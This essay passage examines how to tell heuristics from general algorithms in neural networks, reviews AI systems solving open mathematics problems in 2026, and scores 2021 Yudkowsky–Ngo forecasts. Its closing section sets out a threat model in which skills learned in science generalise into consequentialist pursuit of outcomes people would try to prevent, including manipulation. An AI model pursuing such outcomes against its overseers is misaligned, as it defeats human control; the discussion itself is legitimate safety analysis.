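If a model that retrieves one small step at a time may in effect be running a program, researchers need a way to tell a heuristic from a general algorithm to settle the dispute. AI researchers looked for something similar in the 1980s, when they argued about which of their programs were "deep" and which were "shallow".

### Rules taken from experts

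Expert systems were programs that gave advice in a narrow field. Early ones such as MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, applied if-then rules that programmers had collected from specialists. They often gave correct recommendations, but *What is a deep expert system?* (Keravnou and Washbrook, 1989) says that they did much worse on rare cases, could explain a conclusion only by repeating the rules that had led to it, and failed to notice when a case was outside their field. A program that managed breast cancer, for example, might not recognise that its patient had also developed lung cancer.

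Critics blamed these faults on shallowness and wanted systems that contained a model of causes. Randy Davis designed one for electronic circuits. It held a description of what each part did and how the parts were connected, and used this to work out which fault would explain a wrong reading. But the words "deep" and "shallow" spread without an agreed definition. *What's In a Deep Model?* (1987) said the field had no clear definition of depth, and two years later Keravnou and Washbrook found no general agreement on what it meant.

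In *Deep versus compiled knowledge approaches to diagnostic problem-solving* (1999, first published in 1982), Chandrasekaran and Mittal argued that a diagnostic system can do without a deep model. Someone who has the model can work out its useful consequences in advance and store them as rules, much as a compiler translates a program into machine instructions. They claimed that the compiled rules could efficiently solve every diagnostic problem in their scope.

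Their example was a medical system called MDX. One of its rules counted a high level of a certain liver enzyme as evidence for cholestasis, a condition in which bile does not flow properly. *Distributed Knowledge Base Systems for Diagnosis and Information Retrieval* (Chandrasekaran, 1983) describes how MDX first tested broad categories, such as liver disease, and then tested particular diseases only within the categories it had confirmed. Chandrasekaran's group also wrote a compiler that took a description of how a household electric buzzer works and produced a program for diagnosing faults in the buzzer.

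If this argument is right, a deep model helps a system explain its answers but does not let it solve more problems within its scope. The argument also implies that nobody can recognise shallow knowledge by inspecting it. Keravnou and Washbrook point out that a compiled rule and a shallow one can have the same form and contribute to a conclusion in the same way. They differ in how they arose. A compiled rule summarises a chain of reasoning that the system can reproduce, whereas the only justification for a shallow rule is that it works. MYCIN's rules fit both descriptions. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* treats them as a condensed form of underlying models of disease, but those models were in the specialists' heads, not in the program.

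The same problem arises with addition. Suppose one child works out the 200 facts for adding digits by counting, and another memorizes them. Both add in exactly the same way, and only a change such as a switch to base eight will show how each child learned the facts. A rule's origin therefore helps predict what happens when conditions change. But it is a poor test of whether a method is general, because column addition works for numbers of any length, however the child learned the digit facts. Judging by origin would also class everything a network learns from examples alone as shallow, including the exact method that small networks discovered for addition modulo 113.

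Davis thought that compiling diagnostic rules was misguided, partly because compiled rules build in assumptions that may not hold. Keller's *In Defense of Compilation* (1990) replied that these assumptions are what make the rules fast. Keller used one of Davis's own examples, a device with six components and a decision tree for finding the faulty one. The tree specifies where to measure next. It assumes that only one component is faulty and that no fault hides another, and it needs three measurements on average. If engineers are sure that two components never fail, they can cut the tree to an average of 2.25 measurements. Trusting a third component reduces this to about 1.7. But if a trusted component does fail, the tree may identify a working component as faulty.

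Keller wanted systems to use the compiled tree for ordinary cases and go back to the full model for unusual ones. He considered "deep" and "shallow" relative terms for comparing models, and he placed the two approaches at the ends of a spectrum.

The weaknesses of expert systems may have come from a lack of knowledge rather than from shallowness. In *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems*, Karp and Wilkins (1989) examined the link between the techniques programmers had used and the faults critics complained about, such as poor handling of novel problems. They found evidence only that the systems lacked knowledge. They also found that MYCIN and its contemporaries already used most of the supposedly deep methods alongside the shallow ones, and concluded that a good system needs both.

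This finding is encouraging for those who think patterns can suffice, but it doesn't show that adding more rules would have been enough, since the missing knowledge may have been about causes. Medicine is also a favourable case because the number of known diseases is limited, so a team could in principle write rules for all of them. Nobody could list every sum in a table, because there are infinitely many.

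### A bag large enough for anything

The heuristics hypothesis is a more recent attempt to describe the same difference. It holds that a network's computation consists of many simple learned functions feeding into one another. The person who proposed it in 2024 admitted that its biggest weakness is that almost anything can be broken down into heuristics if enough of them are allowed. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with every prediction about what future systems will do, since a network that plans a coup and one that fails at simple counting could both consist of heuristics.

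The proposer replied that the hypothesis also makes a falsifiable prediction, that people will be able to understand a network once they have broken it down in this way. A critic answered that this prediction doesn't follow from the hypothesis, since a computer isn't easy to understand even though the logic gates it is built from are. The proposer thought that researchers would rarely need to keep so many pieces in mind at once, and that they could use AI to help interpret them.

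The critic suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five earlier ones and influence fewer than five later ones, its inputs and outputs might carry at most 30 bits, and the whole model might have fewer than 50 layers of heuristics. These numbers were only illustrations, but they can be applied to the adding machine made of NAND gates. Each gate has two inputs, and its one-bit output feeds at most three other gates. A machine for 16-digit binary numbers meets the limits, since a signal passes through at most 36 gates in a row. A machine for 64-digit numbers carries out the same column addition but exceeds the limit on layers, since its longest path has 132 gates.

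The limits may also exclude the standard example of a bag of heuristics. When Llama3-8B does arithmetic, about 200 neurons matter in each of its later layers, and many raise the probability of the same answer. This exceeds the limit of five unless researchers count neurons with similar rules as one heuristic. The proposer preferred to leave such limits out until there was more evidence, and accepted that the hypothesis did not yet make many concrete predictions.

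A disagreement over GPT-4 and shift ciphers shows why calling a mechanism a heuristic or an algorithm settles little. One person argued that GPT-4 must have something like an algorithm because it did better at small shifts than a memorised list would explain. The proposer of the hypothesis replied that heuristics could produce the same result. One rule could turn A into B and another B into C, and other parts of the network could apply these rules in sequence, up to a point. The proposer also granted that such a set of rules might count as an algorithm. A network made entirely of heuristics can therefore still carry out a general algorithm, and the remaining question is how to tell whether it does.

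### One description for every size

One possible criterion, based on the definition of a general algorithm, is whether a single finite description covers inputs of every size. Computer scientists similarly call a family of circuits uniform if one program can generate the right circuit for any input length. In a non-uniform family, the circuits for different lengths may have nothing in common.

A non-uniform circuit family can solve problems that no computer program can. One such problem is to decide, for every n, whether program number n in a list of all programs ever stops. The family can solve it because the circuit for inputs of length n only has to store one bit, the answer for program n.

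Column addition meets this standard, but the table of two-digit sums does not. The estimate and the last-digit rule also fail to meet it, because together they stop giving a unique answer once sums reach about 245.

However, the criterion also admits lookup tables, which it ought to exclude. A short program can print the complete table of sums for numbers of any length, so a machine that prints the table and looks up the answer also has one finite description. The usual remedy is to limit how fast the circuit may grow, which excludes the table.

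A harder problem is that every real machine is finite. The clock network accepts only 12,769 sums, so it can't be tested on larger inputs. A laptop is also finite, but people say it runs general algorithms because the same program could handle longer inputs with more memory. We can test a model that writes out its steps in a similar way, by letting it write more of them. The Sokoban network passes this kind of test, since it solved more puzzles when researchers ran the same layers for longer. But the test has no clear meaning for an ordinary network that answers in a single pass, because someone would have to add layers, and nothing in the network determines what weights they should have.

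### How fast the cost grows

Memorising gets more expensive with every new case, so researchers could instead ask how quickly a mechanism has to grow as it covers more cases. The number of stored facts needed to add two numbers shows how this works:

| Digits in each number | Full table of sums | Tables of remainders | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 87 | 200 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3,358 | 200 |
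| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | about 1 million | 200 |

The tables of remainders come from the method that worked for Levesque's lists of numbers. That method identifies a sum from its remainders after division by several primes. For adding two two-digit numbers, the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 are enough, because their product is 210 and no sum exceeds 198. Each prime needs a table with an entry for every pair of remainders, for a total of 4 + 9 + 25 + 49 = 87 entries. This count excludes the steps for finding the remainders and converting them back into a number.

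A collection of weak rules is more compact than column addition for two-digit sums, but column addition needs fewer entries from three digits onwards. The tables of remainders keep growing, though far more slowly than the full table. This criterion therefore produces a scale, with many positions between memorising and a fixed set of facts.

To give equally confident answers on the 113-hour clock, a network needs larger weights for each extra sum it memorises, but the general method needs weights of the same size however many sums it covers.

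In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, researchers at Google DeepMind used this difference to predict something that nobody had reported. If memorising a few sums is more efficient than using the general method, a network that has learned the method should lose it when trained further on a small enough set of sums. Accuracy on the other sums did fall, from 100 per cent to almost zero, once the set was smaller than a certain size, and the strength of the weight decay had no effect on the result. Near that size, a few networks ended up with a mixture of both mechanisms, and one got 83 per cent of new sums right. No other criterion has been this successful at predicting which mechanism a network will keep.

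But the resources a mechanism needs show only how well it covers the cases that were counted. The estimate and the last-digit rule need the same resources for 100 two-digit sums as for all 10,000, so on those sums they look as general as column addition. For a very small set of cases, memorising needs the fewest resources. The sharp division in the clock network also depended on the network having no mechanisms that needed an intermediate amount. The researchers expect language models to contain many circuits that each contribute part of an answer, and they note that efficiency is less well defined there.

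In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues used a different measure, the length of a proof that a network performs well. In small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers, they found that shorter proofs correlated with a better understanding of the mechanism. For the table of two-digit sums, a proof has to check all 10,000 entries. For column addition, a proof that covers numbers of every length only has to check the 200 facts and show that if every column so far is right, the next one will be too.

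A proof can be long even when the mechanism isn't a mass of special cases. The weights of a trained network contain many small irregularities, and a proof has to allow for their worst possible combined effect, even if they cause no mistakes in practice. The length also depends on what the person writing the proof has noticed. The networks that do modular multiplication looked disordered until someone arranged the numbers by their exponents, and any proof about them before then would have been long.

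### Short descriptions

In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of arrows, each labelled with an operation on some kind of data. A program implements the algorithm if you can produce it by replacing each label with code that performs that operation. The complete list of a neural network's calculations satisfies this definition, so every neural network is formally an algorithm. Seiller thinks this misses the point, because people use algorithms to understand and communicate how a computation works. He therefore asks whether a program has a succinct algorithm, one much shorter than the program.

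Most large programs have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than large programs. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs 100 bits long, but fewer than 2⁵¹ descriptions of 50 bits or less. If a fixed procedure turns each description into one program, fewer than one in 500 trillion of these programs can have a description half its length or shorter. A language model may still have a succinct algorithm, because training does not pick weights at random, but researchers can't assume that it does.

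Seiller leaves open how short a succinct algorithm must be, and judging by length alone misclassifies the table of sums. An algorithm can consist of a single arrow labelled "add the two numbers". Any code that adds correctly can replace the label, including a lookup table with 10,000 entries, so by this definition the table implements a very short algorithm. To exclude the table, we have to treat adding single digits, but not two-digit numbers, as a basic operation. That choice is sensible for schoolchildren but less obviously so for Llama3-8B, which processes a number such as 226 as one token.

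The choice of basic operations also affects which algorithm a program implements. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two others, such as 6 for 48 and 18. In one version, the program repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, going from 48 to 30 and then to 12. In another, it divides 48 by 18 and keeps the remainder, 12. Seiller points out that every program for the subtracting version also implements the dividing version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse is not true, since a program can find remainders in other ways. One program therefore implements many algorithms at different levels of detail, so there may be no single answer to which one a network has learned.

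### Matching a network to an algorithm

Most researchers who look inside networks use a more practical criterion. They write down an algorithm, look for a part of the network that corresponds to each of its steps, and check whether changing a part has the effect the algorithm predicts. This is called causal abstraction. Column addition, for example, has a step that produces the carry. If a network adds 36 and 59 this way, some part of it should represent the carry of 1, and setting that part to 0 should change the answer from 95 to 85.

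This approach works well on small networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes automatic ways to sort trained networks by which of two known methods they use for clock addition. But some networks ran several copies of a method in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures that fitted neither description. McCracken and colleagues later argued that the two methods are versions of one procedure, so even when the sorting succeeds, whether two networks count as using different methods depends on the level of detail at which they are described.

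The method can also find an algorithm that isn't there. Suppose a machine has only the full table of two-digit sums, with a separate internal state for each pair of numbers. A researcher can write a rule that assigns "carry 1" to the state for 36 + 59 and "carry 0" to the state for 31 + 54. To remove the carry from 36 + 59 without changing anything else, the researcher then replaces the first state with the second. The tens digits are still 3 and 5, the last digit of the answer is still 5, and the machine outputs 85, as column addition predicts. The table passes the test because the researcher's rule supplies the carry.

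In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. Under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if there are no restrictions on how they match the network's states to the algorithm's steps. In experiments, Sutter's team achieved a perfect match even with language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only simple matching rules, such as requiring each quantity in the algorithm to correspond to a direction in the network's activity. That would exclude the artificial carry if the table's states have no convenient arrangement. But simple rules can miss a real algorithm if the network represents its steps differently. For example, simple probes could read the Othello network's board only after Nanda described the pieces as "mine" and "yours". A successful match is therefore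 good evidence for the algorithm when the rule is simple and the researcher chose it in advance, but a failed match is weak evidence that the algorithm is absent.

### Grades of understanding

In 2025, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz proposed replacing the choice between two classes with three grades of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it has an internal feature that connects the different forms in which a thing appears. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such features into facts and keeps track of those facts as they change. Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that produces the facts, so the model no longer has to memorise each one.

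These grades describe mixed cases better than a single label does. The Othello network tracks the board, which puts it at the second grade, although it does so with many local rules. A model may also have different grades of understanding for different subjects.

The table of sums only lists facts about addition, while column addition generates them from a principle. But the estimate and the last-digit rule also replace 10,000 facts with something compact, so they seem to deserve the highest grade too, even though they fail on longer numbers. Kepler's ellipses raise the same problem, because a principle can be compact and exact in one field but useless just outside it.

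### Kind, degree or range?

Methods written down on paper can differ in kind, as column addition and a finite table of sums do. Adding entries to the table extends its range but never turns it into column addition.

Whether a trained network's mechanism counts as a heuristic or a general algorithm depends on the range of cases considered. All three ways of adding are exact on two-digit numbers, so researchers can rank them only by testing longer numbers or a different base. The classification also depends on which operations are treated as basic. Once researchers have fixed both, the remaining difference is a matter of degree. They can measure much of it by finding out how many stored facts the mechanism needs as the number of cases grows, and how much further it gets with more time.

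This is easy for addition because everyone agrees on what a larger case is. General reasoning has no agreed range of problems or measure of their size. A proof in number theory is not a longer version of planning a journey, and it isn't clear which should count as further from a model's training data. Two people could therefore agree about every circuit in a model and still disagree about whether the model reasons generally, because they have different problems in mind.

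## Does solving open problems in mathematics show general reasoning?

Famous open problems in mathematics are a useful test because everyone agrees they are hard, and no model can have read the answers during training. In 2026, AI systems solved many of them, including the Riemann hypothesis. A model that could only repeat stored solutions would have failed, but the models might have succeeded by searching through known ideas rather than forming new ones.

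### What sceptics expected

In 2025 Taylor Lunt, a blogger, argued that language models were basically incapable of deep thinking. Lunt defined deep thinking as the computationally intensive search that produces new insights, and shallow thinking as applying insights that somebody already has. Lunt's example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. It discovered its strategies during training, using an enormous amount of computation, and only applies them in a match. A language model's weights stop changing after training, so on this view it can use what people have written but can't add to it. Lunt granted that a model could in theory make discoveries by writing out its experiments and noting the lessons. But Lunt thought that doing this for any problem would take new algorithms and, at a rough guess, a million times the computing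 power of GPT-4.5, and did not expect that much computing power within ten years.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made a similar case in a debate with Abram Demski, a fellow AI alignment researcher. Readers asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test selects the best versions. It had found a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Benson-Tilsen thought this indicated little, because he expected such gains on any problem with a lot of algebra to work through. He would take it much more seriously if models produced new concepts that mathematicians found interesting and used in further theory. AlphaEvolve didn't surprise Demski either, though the two disagreed about how much guided search could achieve.

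It can be hard to tell whether an AI system or the people using it formed a concept. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve in October 2025 to study the possible orders of a deck of cards. They wanted pairs of orders for which the network of swaps between them was as complicated as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote about 50 lines of code, and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that these shrank to about five when the number of cards was a power of 2. The short program built hypercubes, a structure that mathematicians had overlooked for fifty years. AlphaEvolve produced the hypercubes while searching for something else, and people then recognised what they were.

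### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be the same distance apart. On a large square grid, each point has four nearest neighbours, which makes about 2n pairs, since each pair involves two points. Each point also has twelve others exactly five grid spacings away, four along the grid lines and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5², which makes about 6n pairs. Other distances give even more pairs, but the number of pairs per point at the best distance grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could do much better than the grid.

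An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. It found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid by a fixed power of n, which OpenAI called a polynomial improvement, according to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026).

*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an August essay co-written by the security expert Bruce Schneier, suggests why people had missed these arrangements. Most mathematicians expected the grid to be essentially the best possible, so they tried to prove the conjecture. The counterexample uses algebraic number theory, and specialists in that field had no particular reason to work on a problem about points in a plane. The essay argues that such a specialist would probably have found a counterexample by deliberately looking for one. The two fields already had some connection, since the grid's score depends on how many ways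 a number can be written as a sum of two squares. The model had to go against the expected answer and apply an existing but distant field.

The essay divides AI's mathematical results into two kinds. Some are counterexamples, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture, which was hard to find among a huge number of possibilities but easy to check. Others, such as the unit distance result, apply known techniques to problems where experts had not thought of using them. In the essay's view, both kinds are creative, but AI had not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework. It offers a guess that this will happen "sooner rather than later".

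### Waves and needles

In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A circular ripple that travels inwards piles up at the centre for an instant and then spreads out again. A wave can therefore be very intense at one moment, but the conjecture limits how intense it can be on average over a period of time.

The result also proves the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. The two are connected because a wave can be broken down into narrow beams that travel in different directions. If beams in every direction could fit into a tiny region, they would overlap for a long time and the wave would stay focused, which the result rules out. Mathematicians proved the conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025, and the new theorem covers every dimension. OpenAI reported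 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models found the proof on 18 October and had a version the next day in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof.

Schneier's explanation for the unit distance result doesn't work for the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture was central to its field, and specialists had been trying to prove it, so the models did not succeed by looking where nobody else had.

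### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

AI systems reached the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August Anthropic described a failed attempt by Claude that still proved a new partial result, that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line. Brian Conrey had proved this for two fifths in 1989. In October OpenAI's model proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) cites a version that rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis.

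*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. A certain weighted sum over the primes stays below a limit throughout long ranges. This is the hard part.
2. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push the sum above that limit, so there are none.
3. Every zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

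The first step adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 roots, counting repeats. To show that an equation has few solutions, one can build a polynomial with a repeated root at each solution. If the degree is 12 and every solution is a triple root, there are at most four solutions.

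Repeated roots depend on differentiation, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge's announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes a substitute made from theta lifts, an existing construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift acts as one more repetition of a root. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, or a thousand lifts for numbers up to a million. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in size must be 0.

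Alpöge wrote that he guided the work to the right setting by analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude then far outpaced him. Because of his guidance, the proof is not evidence of what a model can do without a mathematician, although the unit distance result is.

It is unclear how new the ideas are. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof seems to contain a new connection, since it links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that surprised mathematicians. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof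 used many things "that people had toyed with", while the full proof seemed at first glance to have completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of it was theory-building and how much was existing technique.

We can infer little from the proof's length about whether finding it took general reasoning or brute force. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, and five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut it to 76,000 with Claude's help. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that both versions passed every check. He has also written a 265-page guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that leaves out the hard estimate.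 So far, mathematicians have written out the second and third steps much more fully than the first, where any new concept would probably be.

### Search or new concepts?

Much of AI's work on open problems in 2026 fits Yudkowsky's 2021 recipe for shallow theorem proving, which combines a wide memory, a deep search and a program to check the results. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that AI tools had helped solve about 100 of Erdős's problems in a few months, mostly by finding forgotten results or combining existing theorems. It also reported at least two cases in which a model had built an original proof with little human input.

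Later results also drew on a wide range of known ideas. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favourite trick of his in two of the solutions. He called both "deeply creative" and said the two problems could hardly be further apart.

A method that searches should fail often, but a low success rate doesn't distinguish search from insight very well, because human mathematicians also fail at most open problems they try. Two papers report low rates for AI systems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's October results covered 372 of about 4,000 problems the model had attempted, or about 9 per cent. Around six in ten of the 372 were full solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five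 AI systems the same 68 open problems and $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3 per cent).

The amount of computing used is more informative. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average October result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. A blind search could not find a long proof with that much computing, so the model must have been good at choosing which ideas to try. Lunt thought that deep thinking needed vastly more computing power than models had. Either these problems took no deep thinking, and much of research mathematics doesn't require it, or Lunt's estimate was far too high.

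Checking also plays a smaller role than Yudkowsky's recipe suggests. Only 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and according to Bubeck, the model that solved the unit distance problem worked without a proof checker. Checkable answers may still have been essential in training.

Counterexamples account for little of AI's success on open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) compared AI and human results on the 300 open problems that papers mention most. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. It also found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. AI companies did not compile that list, so they can't have filled it with problems that suited their models.

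These counts do not test the other half of Schneier's classification. A general proof can consist entirely of known techniques applied in a new setting, and nobody has counted how many of the AI proofs do. Requiring new techniques may be too strict, since most human proofs would fail that standard. Sauer remarked that mathematicians are commonly said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse.

Before an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters expected a proof to take longer. Tao had said "maybe 2050" 35 days earlier, and forecasts on the site Metaculus had pointed to 2035. Many researchers had assumed that the proof would require a new theory. They may have been right, and the AI built one, or they may have overestimated the depth of the problem, as many people once did with Go. Until mathematicians understand the hard step of the proof, the surprise supports both explanations equally.

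### Solving and understanding

In September Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The Riemann proof soon became an extreme example of solving a problem without understanding the solution. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but "we just don't know what the proof is".

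The medallists' complaint is about what mathematicians gain, so it does not show that the models lack understanding. A person can also solve a problem and explain the solution badly. The complaint does make Benson-Tilsen's test more attractive, because concepts that other people can use are evidence of more than the ability to reach a correct answer.

Mathematicians have begun to apply the AI results and to improve their proofs. They can apply a theorem without understanding its proof. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* reports that one mathematician used OpenAI's result on zeta zeros to prove facts about quadratic number fields. Improving a proof usually takes some grasp of its ideas. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites Lamzouri's new proof of Claude's August result and an improvement by Knausgård, both within two months. OpenAI's *Ten advances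 in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the unit distance disproof has also inspired further work.

This is closer to what Benson-Tilsen asked for, but improving an argument is not the same as adopting a new concept from it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) credits the October papers with "clever new ideas" and expects mathematicians to find many uses for them once they understand them. Benson-Tilsen had warned that even a concept mathematicians like might be only a small step towards general intelligence.

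### Work that no program can check

After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the results would be evidence of a powerful method for one kind of problem rather than of general reasoning.

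Work that people have to judge is therefore an important comparison. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This rapid progress is hard to explain if models improve only where a program can mark their answers. But freelance projects usually require familiar skills and care over many steps, and seldom an idea that nobody has had before.

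OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers work closer to science. In October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Code is generally easier to test automatically than a judgement about a training run, so ease of checking can't fully explain what the agents do well.

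There is less evidence about theories of the physical world. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that AI will advance fastest in deductive fields, because physics needs experiments to decide between consistent theories. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without obtaining a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have failed at the same task for decades, so this failure shows little about the model.

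### Scoring the 2021 forecasts

| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow methods can do mathematics (Ngo predicted it, Yudkowsky allowed it) | AI solved many of the most famous open problems | Right about the ability, unclear about the method |
| Mathematics is shallower than science (both) | The most striking results came in mathematics and theoretical computer science | Held so far |
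| GPT-4 will not write correct science papers (Yudkowsky) | It did not | Held |
| Shallow methods will probably not produce such papers within five years (Yudkowsky) | AI wrote hundreds of papers that solve open problems in mathematics | Depends on what counts as science and as shallow |
| More layers alone will not make GPT-3's design generally intelligent (Yudkowsky) | Developers also added reinforcement learning and long chains of thought | No test |
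| No further change of method will be as large as the rise of deep learning (Ngo) | The leading systems are still deep neural networks | Held so far |
| Nanotechnology needs deep thought (Yudkowsky) | Nobody has invented the kind he meant | No test |

Yudkowsky's guess that narrow AI would stall before it overtook even the weakest human researchers looks like the clearest failed prediction, though he had already made an exception for theorem proving and could say that today's models are no longer narrow. In mathematics, AI went from school competitions in July 2025 to the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months later, with no sign of a plateau below the best mathematicians. This fits Ngo's view better, because he expected no ceiling between the weakest researchers and the best.

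Compared with Ngo, Yudkowsky also expected skills learned on short tasks to transfer better to long ones. The work that led to the Riemann proof took about six weeks, which seems to support Yudkowsky's view. But Alpöge was present throughout and could keep track of the argument, so a fair test would require a model to complete a project of similar length alone.

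## What follows for dangerous generalisation?

In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (September 2021), Ngo predicted that AI would surpass people at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of science while it was still far from generally intelligent. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. He was not so fine with an AI designing molecular machines, which he thought was a different order of problem and one that only a dangerous system could solve.

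Yudkowsky never set out his reasons as a list, but in the debates they come to roughly this:

1. Hard science, such as inventing nanotechnology, takes deep problem-solving patterns.
2. These patterns are simple, and very different fields share them.
3. A system that learns them in one field therefore becomes able to work in others, whether or not anyone wants it to.
4. The shared patterns include consequentialism, which here means choosing outputs by what they bring about.
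5. A system that can do hard science is therefore close to being able to pursue outcomes in the wider world, including outcomes that people would try to prevent.

He qualified almost every step with "by default", because he was predicting what people would build first with methods like today's. The argument also needs a premise about the system's aims, because a system that could pursue an outcome against people's wishes won't necessarily do so. Soares supplied one in 2022.

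### Red cars and blue cars

To explain how an ability spreads, Yudkowsky imagined training a system to drive only red cars. Steering and braking work the same way in blue cars, so the skills it learns will be very close to those that blue cars require. The first system to drive red cars well is unlikely to be helpless in a blue one, though such a system is possible in principle if someone works out how to build it. He thought that proving theorems and manipulating people are also more alike than they look, because people reuse much of the same reasoning for both.

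In his first conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will think them more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make people lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Knowing about both biases doesn't help anyone work out how much theorem proving and manipulation share.

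Ngo thought a theorem prover could become far better than any human without acquiring goals in the real world. He argued that people want power mainly because evolution rewarded their ancestors for things like taking over the tribe, and that nobody would reward a theorem prover for that. Yudkowsky denied that this was the only reason people want power, but accepted much of the rest. He thought an AI at the level of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He worried more about one at Einstein's level. He pointed out that von Neumann helped develop the theory of utility functions and had opinions about politics, rather than staying a pure specialist.

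Experiments on small models give this premise mixed support. Training on nested string functions improved a model's play at Countdown, but in *OMEGA*, training a model on two mathematical skills separately usually helped little with problems that needed both. This suggests that skills don't always carry over easily, even between neighbouring parts of mathematics.

Large language models can't test the premise well, because their training text covers cars of every colour. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked why a system powerful enough to invent nanotechnology would not also notice itself and the humans in the world. A language model trained on ordinary text has learned a great deal about humans, and about AI, before it invents anything.

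### How useful can a safe system become?

Yudkowsky hoped a system might stay in a state he called "safe shallowness", in which it is useful but has not learned patterns general enough to make it dangerous. He regarded AlphaFold as safe and expected the same of its successor, but he had doubts about a model he discussed with Ngo, which was trained on scientific papers.

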